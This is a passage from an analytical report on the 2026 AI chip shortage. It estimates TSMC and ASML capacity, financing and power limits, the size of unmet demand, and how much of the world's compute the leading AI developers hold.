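TSMC has raised its planned capital expenditure since The Economist made its comparison. In April it planned to spend about $55 billion in 2026, and in July it raised that to $60–64 billion, according to Zhitong Finance's *TSM.US (TSM.US) FY26Q2 conference call* (2026). It kept to that range in October. The new figure is about 50% more than it spent in 2025, while it expects sales to grow by about 44%. The Economist had noted that TSMC's capital expenditure fell from around half of its sales in 2022 to a third in 2026, and on the new figures that fall has stopped. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, though TSMC has not given a figure.

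Wei said in October that TSMC was expanding at an unprecedented speed. 张's summary of the call counts nearly 25 projects under way, while the transcript and 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, both give nearly 20 fabs. TSMC plans 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. It does not normally add capacity for a node that has reached its planned size, but it is making an exception for 3 nm:

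| New 3 nm plant | Volume production expected |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned |
| Tainan, a further plant | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Finished AI chips will follow a few months after each of these dates. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027. According to CNAS, customers have already booked that node through 2028 and reserved all the output of a fourth Arizona fab before TSMC had begun to build it.

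The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the last, sustaining that growth takes about 1.56 times as many chips every year. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which by itself would provide over 1.4 times as many wafers for AI chips. By a rough calculation, TSMC would then need to raise its total 3 nm output by only about a tenth in 2027. In 2028, even taking every remaining 3 nm wafer from phones and computers would add just 16%, so total 3 nm output would have to grow by about a third.

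The calculation leaves out the tendency of new chips to get faster by using more silicon, which would raise the number of wafers needed. It also leaves out a move to 2 nm, which would take some of the load off the 3 nm lines, and memory, which might run out before capacity at either node. Still, it suggests that AI chip output can keep growing quickly in 2027, mostly at the expense of other products, and that sustaining that growth will be harder in 2028.

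The shortage could persist even if output kept growing at the old rate, because demand may grow faster. In April 2026 Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027. By June he was telling shareholders that this would take a long time. 郑 reports that in October Wei said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts.

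### Too few machines

TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of its Arizona site on 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, told customers in his speech that he had no more wafers to give them, and he blamed the firms that make TSMC's machines. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) quotes him as saying, "they did not give us enough tools". He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research in the audience and told customers to remember their faces.

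He was joking, and his company would prefer that customers direct their complaints elsewhere, but he had made the same point seriously six months earlier. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reported in June that TSMC was short of machines for advanced chips, and that the toolmakers attributed this to shortages of parts from their own suppliers. In October, TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, acknowledged that machines were in tight supply but said TSMC had planned its needs with the toolmakers well in advance.

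ASML matters most because it is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026). Both increases together would bring capacity to about 1.7 times its 2026 level. ASML said in October that its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to expand further. Some customers already want to secure machines for 2030, according to Shilov's *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

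TSMC and ASML both gain from telling investors that demand exceeds supply, but their accounts of the shortage agree. If they are right, the main cause of delay changed during 2026. In March, SemiAnalysis described TSMC as short of clean rooms for new machines. By December, Wei was describing a shortage of machines for the fabs. Faster tool deliveries can relieve a machine shortage sooner than construction can relieve a clean-room shortage, though ASML does not expect to catch up before 2029.

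### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

AI chip designers could in principle go to another foundry. Samsung and Intel are both trying to win their orders with government support, but both lag behind TSMC and neither could help quickly. Chip designs are tied to one node well before production, so a designer who chose Samsung at the end of 2026 might not have chips until 2028 or 2029.

Wei has dismissed both rivals. In June 2026 he said that TSMC's South Korean competitor aimed to catch up within ten years, but had set itself the same goal 20 years earlier. Wei's opinion of his competitors is weak evidence. Intel's own chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, gave stronger evidence the same month when he said that Intel would keep using TSMC to make some of its advanced chips.

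Intel's packaging is a more practical alternative, but the dies that go into it usually still come from TSMC. On its July call, TSMC welcomed rival packaging because it helps TSMC sell more wafers (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). More packaging from Intel could therefore make the wafer shortage worse.

In March 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced Terafab, a chip factory project. He wants it to produce more processing power each year than the whole chip industry does now. The Economist expects no production before 2028, and then only a fraction of the output Musk wants. TSMC has since begun talks about using capacity at Terafab, on condition that TSMC runs the plant. If they agree, Terafab would become an extra TSMC site instead of a competitor.

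Any new fab for the most advanced chips also needs machines from ASML. While those are scarce, each one that goes to Terafab, Samsung or Intel leaves one fewer for TSMC or a memory maker. A rival could still add to total output if it had idle production lines that AI chip designers were willing to use, or if it got more working chips out of each machine than TSMC does. Given TSMC's record, a rival is unlikely to get more out of each machine for now.

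### Electricity

Before chips ran short, the most common complaint was that data centres lacked power. Microsoft and OpenAI later named different limits, which CNAS attributes to the contracts and assets each firm already had. A company that secures plenty of chips first runs short of powered sites to install them in, and vice versa.

A power shortage can also lead to a chip shortage, because a company that expects to be short of power orders only the chips it can run. Suppose a cloud company would like 1.5 million chips for 2026, but in 2024 it expects to have power for only one million. It orders a million, and the foundry plans its fabs accordingly. If the company then finds enough power for the rest, perhaps by generating its own on site, it will want another 500,000 chips that nobody has the capacity to make. Firms can find extra power in a year or two, but a new fab takes longer. The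 power shortage of 2024 and 2025 may therefore have helped cause the chip shortage of 2026. CNAS describes this mechanism but doesn't estimate how many orders chipmakers lost.

There is fairly good evidence that chips had become the tighter limit by 2026. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction. TSMC sent teams to the United States to check how quickly customers were building data centres and whether they had the power for them. Wei said in October that the cloud companies were well prepared. He has an interest in reassuring investors, but TSMC would be left with idle fabs if its teams overestimated how ready customers were.

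Lead times support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years to build, while a new fab takes four or five. A firm in a hurry can build a data centre much faster. Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

Local opposition could make power and building sites the main limit again. According to a count cited by The Economist, opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of American data-centre projects in 2025. In April 2026 legislators in Maine voted to ban data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but more than ten other states were considering similar measures. A ban in one state would have little effect because companies can often move projects elsewhere, but bans in many states at once could leave chips with no data centre to house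 them.

### Money

If money were the limit, lenders would be turning AI developers away or charging them more than they could pay. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tests this on Anthropic, which announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion, that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply.

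About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google TPU systems totalling more than one gigawatt of power. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the systems and leases them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when Google's chips sell, has agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported $29 billion. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. The unprotected $4.5 billion, which is repaid last, pays 8.5%.

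A further $15.2 billion is for building five data centres. Fluidstack will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the compute of leading developers. The best evidence for this is the $4.5 billion lent without a supplier's guarantee, because those lenders took the risk of Anthropic failing. Most of the other lenders relied at least partly on Broadcom or Google, and it is unclear how much debt such guarantees can cover. Broadcom and its partners describe the TPU deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would need close to $700 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportion. Its exposure would fall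 as developers repaid the earlier deals, but the commitment would still be enormous for one company.

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or about $40 billion a year. Few other companies' sales are growing as fast, so lenders may be less generous to them.

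The large cloud companies can draw on older, profitable businesses, but their spending is catching up with the cash those businesses bring in. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capital expenditure of the five largest was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date could move by about a quarter either way depending on which years the trend includes, and it varies widely between companies. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by June, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

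If spending kept growing by 70% a year and cash flow by 23%, then one year after the two were equal, spending would be 38% higher than cash flow (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38). The companies would have to cover 28% of their spending from savings, lenders or shareholders, and that share would rise to nearly half after another year. Some have already started raising money this way. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, as The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports, and Amazon has sold bonds. Amazon's free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital expenditure, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026).

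None of this had slowed spending by the summer. Analysts' average forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, and all five companies remained profitable. But the companies have come to depend more on investors' confidence, which can fall much faster than chip-making capacity. If lending stopped, cloud companies would cancel chip orders, which would end the chip shortage but slow the growth of compute.

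Money is already the tighter limit for some firms. The Information, introducing a discussion with executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, calls capital rather than compute the main bottleneck. These much smaller cloud firms have to borrow heavily for each expansion, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity can cost as much as $50 billion.

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that investors will build in steps rather than commit a trillion dollars at once, waiting to see whether each step pays off before funding the next. Each step would also take longer than the last, because larger ones need new data centres, then power plants, then fabs. Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to the lead time. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, and the longer lead times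 would push that back to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be considerably smaller and that determined builders might shorten the waits.

Growth in the first year contradicted the forecast. When Epoch AI made the forecast, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's growth at threefold and Anthropic's at fourfold. A year is too short to reject the argument, because developers were still filling data centres and using chips that suppliers had planned earlier. But its account of investors already looks doubtful, since lenders put up tens of billions for Anthropic before they could see the returns. Chipmakers did wait for proof of demand, and their new fabs will mostly open in 2027 and 2028.

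## What revenue and production figures say about the size of the shortage

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. TSMC, which makes its chips, took in $46.7 billion in the three months to September, up 41%. Neither company publishes how many AI chips it made, and neither revenue figure includes chips that buyers wanted but couldn't get. Analysts can estimate compute from the revenue, but estimating unmet demand takes other evidence, most of it weaker.

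### How Nvidia can double while TSMC grows by two fifths

TSMC's growth looks slow beside Nvidia's partly because TSMC has many other customers. 郑 reports that high-performance computing, which includes server and computer processors as well as AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the quarter, and smartphones 21%. If AI chips made up a quarter of TSMC's sales a year ago and sales of them have since doubled, the rest of its business had to grow by only about 22% for total sales to grow by 41%.

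TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm, 10% from 7 nm and 8% from 2 nm. Its 3 nm revenue was therefore at most $15.4 billion. A year earlier the 3 nm share was 23%, or at most $7.6 billion. Revenue from the node used for the newest AI chips may therefore have grown nearly as fast as Nvidia's. But TSMC also makes phone and computer processors at 3 nm, and revenue by node doesn't show who bought the wafers.

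TSMC also receives only a small part of what Nvidia's customers pay. Its wafers and packaging account for roughly $2,000 of the price of a B200, which sells for $30,000 or more. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose $56 billion from a year earlier. If five or six cents of each dollar went to TSMC, that increase brought TSMC about $3 billion, less than a quarter of its own growth of $13.6 billion. TSMC probably received somewhat more, because Rubin uses more expensive wafers and TSMC also makes other chips in Nvidia's systems.

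A bigger markup explains very little of the doubling. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% in 2025 to 74.8% in 2026, which means it charged $3.76 for each dollar of production cost in 2025 and $3.97 in 2026, an increase of about 6%.

The margin doesn't rule out price increases that pass on higher costs. A chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 has a 75% margin. If the cost rises to $12,000 and the price to $48,000, the margin is still 75% and revenue is 20% higher, but the customer gets no more compute. Rising memory costs may be having a similar effect. *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors in August that scarce and expensive memory was weighing on its margins. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that in November the company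 revised its pricing for fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, because of rising costs.

A change in the products sold can also raise revenue faster than compute. Epoch AI uses a price of $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300, but both have the same 8-bit speed, about 2.5 times that of an H100. A customer who buys a B300 instead of a B200 therefore pays 16% more for the same number of H100-equivalents, though the B300 also has 50% more memory and does 4-bit arithmetic faster.

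The delay between wafer production and chip sales matters less. The chips Nvidia sold in its October quarter used wafers that TSMC made in the spring and summer. But Nvidia's revenue had also grown by 106% in the July quarter, and TSMC expects growth of about 44% over all of 2026, so shifting the comparison by a quarter leaves most of the gap.

Inventories are harder to rule out. Nvidia may have sold chips it built earlier or stockpiled dies and memory for later, and outsiders can only estimate which.

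The accounts are therefore enough to dismiss markup and timing as the main explanation, but not to distinguish a rise in volume from cost-driven price increases, a more expensive product mix or sales from inventory. They also don't show how much of TSMC's growth came from AI.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by taking its reported revenue, subtracting what didn't come from AI chips, and dividing the rest by the price of a chip. The table applies that method to the October 2026 quarter, using the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the first two deductions. It counts all sales of older chips as B300s, which already made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales a year earlier.

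| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with data-centre revenue | As reported | $107.6 billion |
| Remove networking equipment | 82.5% is left | $88.8 billion |
| Remove software and cloud services | 97% is left | $86.1 billion |
| Set Rubin aside | $20 billion of sales | $66.1 billion |
| Divide by the price of a B300 | $43,000 | 1.54 million chips |
| Multiply by the B300's speed | 2.53 times an H100 | 3.9 million H100-equivalents |

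Rubin needs a separate estimate because this was its first quarter of sales and its price per chip is uncertain. The $20 billion of Rubin sales adds 1.2 million H100-equivalents if a dollar spent on Rubin buys as much compute as a dollar spent on a B300, and 2.4 million if it buys twice as much. Nvidia's total for the quarter is then 5.1 to 6.2 million.

The B300's price is also uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of $38,000 to $49,000 widens the estimate to between 4.4 and 7.1 million. The estimate may also assume too small a share of revenue for networking, because Nvidia's networking sales have been growing quickly. If networking now makes up a quarter of data-centre revenue, the estimate falls by about 9%.

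Epoch AI's data show about 2.4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia for July to September 2025. The central estimate for 2026 is 2.1 to 2.6 times as large. Most of that range comes from the assumption about Rubin, so analysts will be able to estimate the growth rate much more precisely once they know Rubin's price.

Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method, when Jensen Huang disclosed in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, and Epoch AI couldn't fully explain why. The model may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, whereas Epoch AI's split implied $126 billion.

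An error of 15% is tolerable when output more than doubles in a year. The estimates for other designers are weaker. According to Epoch AI, most of its 90% intervals span about a factor of two, and it is least confident about Amazon, whose estimates are based on indirect evidence and a few analysts' reports. The database omits some chips, including Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA.

A count of chips can be as misleading as a count of dollars, as Google's TPUs illustrate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the second quarter's figure in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's January 2026 data put the third quarter of 2025 at about 780,000 chips and 0.8 million H100-equivalents. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, the number of chips barely changed in a year while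 their total compute grew 2.5-fold.

### The growth of the world's stock

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, a total it reached by adding up such conversions for every quarter and designer. The actual number of AI chips sold by then happens to be about the same, because millions of older and smaller chips that are slower than an H100 offset the many newer ones that are much faster.

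Epoch AI estimates that the stock of compute tripled during 2025 and that the industry added 2.7 times as much that year as in 2024. The two growth rates are consistent. If the stock tripled to 20 million, the industry added about 13.3 million in 2025. Dividing by 2.7 gives 4.9 million for 2024, which leaves 1.7 million from all earlier years.

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its October figure is lower, at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This doesn't by itself mean that growth slowed after January, because only the older average includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI also saw signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July.

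If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the industry will add about 33 million H100-equivalents, or just over 8 million a quarter, and the stock will end the year near 53 million. The third-quarter estimates for Nvidia and Google total 7 or 8 million before counting Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so the 2.5-fold trend looks about right.

A much simpler way to check these growth rates is to multiply the growth in spending by the growth in compute per dollar. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure has been growing by about 70% a year. If compute per dollar grows by 30% a year, which Epoch AI took as the historical rate, new compute should grow by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2, each year.

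That is lower than the growth Epoch AI measured, probably because the 30% figure is too low. Epoch AI has since calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Using 49% gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, which matches the measured trend.

The agreement is weaker for single years. Value for money hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Blackwell. Purchases in 2025 were 91% better value than in 2024, so the product for 2025 is 1.7 × 1.91 = 3.2, well above the 2.7 that Epoch AI estimated from chip sales.

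Part of the difference is that capital expenditure isn't the same as spending on chips. In Epoch AI's price data, chip purchases rose from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, or 63% after inflation. The rest probably comes from how the two studies measure performance. The price study counts speed at 4-bit arithmetic, and on that measure B300s deliver about a third more performance per dollar than B200s. H100-equivalents count only 8-bit speed, on which the B300 is about 14% worse value than the B200. For new compute to grow 2.7-fold on 63% more spending, each dollar must have bought about 1.65 times as much 8-bit compute.

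Applying a fixed rate of improvement to Nvidia's revenue underestimates growth when a new generation takes over, as Rubin began to do in late 2026, and overestimates it between transitions.

All these figures also count chips when they are sold, not when they start running. Nvidia may book revenue when it sells to a server maker, before the cloud company has the chips. The delay between delivery and use is getting shorter. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by late that year. A shorter delay gives AI developers a one-time increase in the compute they can use, without any increase in chip production.

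### Signs of unmet demand

Revenue can't measure unmet demand, because it counts only the chips that were sold. The gap between supply and demand also depends on price. When TSMC holds its prices steady, customers who want more wafers have to queue. In the rental market, owners can raise hourly GPU prices until some customers give up, so the queue may disappear even though GPUs are still scarce.

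Rental prices are useful evidence because customers actually pay them. Epoch AI estimated that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, although rents normally fall as chips age.

The price rise can be used to roughly estimate the size of the shortage. Suppose buyers want 1% less compute for each 1% increase in price. At the old price, they would have wanted about 30% more than was available. If they are twice as sensitive to price, they would have wanted 69% more. Without a shortage, rents might have fallen by 15% over the same months, in which case actual rents were about 53% higher than they would have been. Excess demand would then be 53% under the first assumption about sensitivity and 134% under the second. The evidence for a shortage is strong, but the estimate of the shortage's size depends heavily on buyers' sensitivity to price, which can't be determined from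 these prices.

Some large buyers seem to be paying far more than the average. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If all the money were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying up to $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, or about $50,000 a year, twice the purchase price of an H100. The real rate is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, and the rent also covers buildings and equipment. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

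Meta is extending the life of some older data centres because, it said, "new server procurement cannot keep pace with demand growth in the near term". CNAS attributes this to the shortage of ordinary memory, so it is better evidence of a shortage of servers than of AI chips.

TSMC's 3 nm utilisation rose from about 70% in early 2025 to full capacity late that year. The rise is good evidence of when the 3 nm shortage began but poor evidence of its size, because utilisation would be the same whether customers wanted 5% more than TSMC could make or twice as much.

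TSMC reportedly refused orders from Nvidia and Broadcom, but no one has published the size of those orders, which would show how large the shortage is. The closest available figure is the cut in analysts' forecast of Google's 2026 output, from four million chips to three million. If Google wanted four million, the new forecast is 75% of its demand.

Long order books don't measure the shortage either. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Memory made up much of the July total, and its share was 57% if the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* covers the same contracts.

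Nvidia spent about $29 billion producing the goods it sold in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would last more than three years, or about two if the cost grows by 70% a year. Nvidia plainly expects to sell many more chips, but its commitments could also rise because memory costs more or because it wants to book capacity before its rivals do. Lack of cash wasn't limiting Nvidia, which returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, almost as much as it spent producing what it sold.

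In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers' projections pointed to growth "doubling next year". The company forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and described that forecast as supply-constrained. If demand doubles and supply grows by 70%, supply will meet 85% of demand (1.7 ÷ 2).

This estimate's advantage is that both numbers come from the company that knows the most about its customers' plans. But the projections may include duplicate orders, and the starting point may not fully count customers who went without in 2026. Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast in November, so the gap is now smaller if customers' projections have stayed the same.

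Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reports a larger gap, with Nvidia's supply covering only about 70% of demand. Kress's comparison implies 85%, and Chen's figure may be a misreading of the 70% growth forecast that Nvidia had given a few days earlier.

By far the largest estimate came from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who said in November 2025 that advanced capacity was "not enough, not enough, still not enough" and that demand was about three times what TSMC could produce. Taken literally, his estimate means TSMC could meet about a third of demand.

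There are good reasons to doubt that demand for compute was literally three times supply. About nine months earlier, almost a third of TSMC's 3 nm capacity had been idle. Rental prices would also probably have risen by more than 30% if demand had been that high. In the calculation above, prices are 53% higher than they would otherwise have been. For a price increase of that size to be consistent with demand at three times supply, buyers would have to cut their use by about 2.6% for each 1% increase in price.

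Wei may still have been describing his order book accurately. Wafers account for a small part of an AI chip's price, so chip designers have good reason to ask for far more wafers at TSMC's prices than they get. But they might not have been able to turn three times as many wafers into AI chips, since they would also have needed three times as much memory and packaging.

| Estimate | What was short | Share of demand met |
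|---|---|---|
| TechSoda, start of 2026 | CoWoS packaging | about 80% |
| TechSoda, end of 2026 | CoWoS packaging | about 90% |
| Kress's growth figures | Nvidia's products, fiscal 2028 | 85% |
| Analysts cited by CNAS | Google's chips, 2026 | 75% |
| Chen | Nvidia's products, August 2026 | about 70%, possibly a misreading |
| Wei, November 2025 | TSMC's advanced wafers | about 33% |

### How large the shortage could be

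Leaving Wei's remark aside, these figures suggest that the industry met somewhere between 70% and 90% of the demand for AI chips in 2026, so buyers wanted about 10% to 45% more than they got. This range is uncertain because the estimates cover different products and dates, and several come from companies that benefit when investors believe demand is strong. Rental prices are also compatible with a larger shortage if buyers are very sensitive to price.

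A gap of this size amounts to a few months of growth. If supply met 80% of demand, filling every order would have taken 25% more compute. When new compute grows 2.5-fold a year, output rises by 25% in about three months, so the industry would be about three months behind demand. The delay would be about five months if supply met 70% of demand, and about one and a half months if it met 90%. If demand really were three times supply, the delay would be about 14 months.

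The effect on the stock is smaller, because the stock includes chips from earlier years. In 2026 an extra 25% would be about 8 million H100-equivalents, which would increase the stock of roughly 53 million by 15%. Some buyers probably lacked the power or buildings to run all the extra chips, which would make the usable increase smaller.

A shortage can last for years while compute grows very quickly. If buyers want 100 units of new compute in the first year, 250 in the second and 625 in the third, and the industry makes 80, 200 and 500, a fifth of demand goes unmet every year. Yet output grows 2.5-fold a year, as fast as demand. The shortage makes compute arrive about three months later than buyers would like but doesn't reduce its growth rate.

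If demand instead grew faster than output, tripling from 100 to 300 and then 900, the same output would meet 80% of it in the first year, 67% in the second and 56% in the third. Compute would grow more slowly than buyers wanted, and the delay would lengthen each year.

Some evidence suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to process them. That evidence covers only inference, and tokens per chip can rise quickly as hardware and software improve. Kress's figures also imply a widening gap in 2027, with customers planning for 100% growth and Nvidia for 70%. Revenue growth of 70% could still keep new compute growing about 2.5-fold a year if each dollar continues to buy about 50% more compute each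 year, though rising memory costs make that less certain.

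## Who holds the world's AI chips and how developers divide their use

Premise 2 is that leading developers can't escape a chip shortage for long by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. How long this can work depends on the share they already have and how fast it is rising.

### The five developers with the most compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether they rented it or got it from a parent company:

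| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they had about 6.1 million. That was 38% of the compute then running worldwide if chips take three months to install, or 51% if they take six. In May, Epoch AI had judged that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute, and the newer figures are consistent with that unless installation takes about six months. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had between 18% and 24%.

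The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own far more chips than the two labs use and don't publish how many the labs use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total and by far the most of any company, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as recommendation systems, so it may have had less compute than OpenAI rented. Meta owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and many of its chips run the software that selects posts and advertisements on Instagram.

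The figure for Anthropic relies mainly on an estimate by its rival OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, $6.8 billion against $16.3 billion. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's. Amazon's data centres provide a separate check. Its Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic probably also uses a site in Mississippi with about 200,000. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million is plausible.

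The rest of the world's AI compute serves smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommendation systems at Google and Meta, and work on images, sound, biology and robotics. The leading developers can outbid these users.

### How soon the leaders run out of room

If a group's compute grows faster than the world's, its share of the total doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(*a*/*b*) years, where *a* and *b* are the factors by which the group's compute and the world's grow each year. In Epoch AI's illustration, the group's compute grows fourfold a year and the world's threefold, so its share doubles every 2.4 years. A group that starts with 20% would have 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three, 63% after four and 80% after 4.8.

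Small changes in either growth rate move these dates a long way:

| Group's yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time to double its share | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5 years | 9.0 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4-fold | 2.65-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.4 years | 2.7 years |

The 2.65-fold rate is roughly what the world's stock will grow by in 2026 if it ends the year near 53 million.

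OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew faster in 2025 than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year, and Anthropic from 209,000 to 1.19 million. Their combined compute grew 4.9-fold, close to the bottom row of the table. The starting figures are uncertain, though. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending instead of its power use, it got 506,000 for 2024 and 1.64 million for 2025, which would make the combined growth about fourfold.

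Compute growth at OpenAI and Anthropic does not seem to have slowed much in 2026, when chips ran short. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 budget. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each company at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, about three times OpenAI's capacity a year earlier and four times Anthropic's. New chips also do more computation per watt, so computing power would grow faster than capacity measured in gigawatts.

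Leading developers may have less room to increase their share of the world's compute than the arithmetic implies. Google and Meta earn a great deal from recommendation systems and won't rent out all the chips that run them, and American developers can't count on getting chips that Chinese companies own. Suppose developers can realistically obtain only 60% of the world's compute. Two developers that start with a combined 20% would reach that limit in 3.8 years if their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Competition among the leaders shortens the time further. If all five developers start with a combined 38% and grow at the same rate, they reach 80% in 2.6 years.

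Premise 2 therefore looks wrong for 2026 and 2027 and probably right by about 2030. At 2025 growth rates, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would reach the 80% mark between late 2028 and late 2030. Prices would probably start to constrain them earlier, because the last users to give up their chips are the ones who value them most.

After that, the leaders' compute can grow only about as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to quadruple its output every year. If AI companies spend $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2027 and each dollar buys 49% more compute every year, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year, to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, which is around 7% of current world GDP. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because the stock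 of chips would still be growing and developers could keep training new models with the chips they had.

### Chips that change hands

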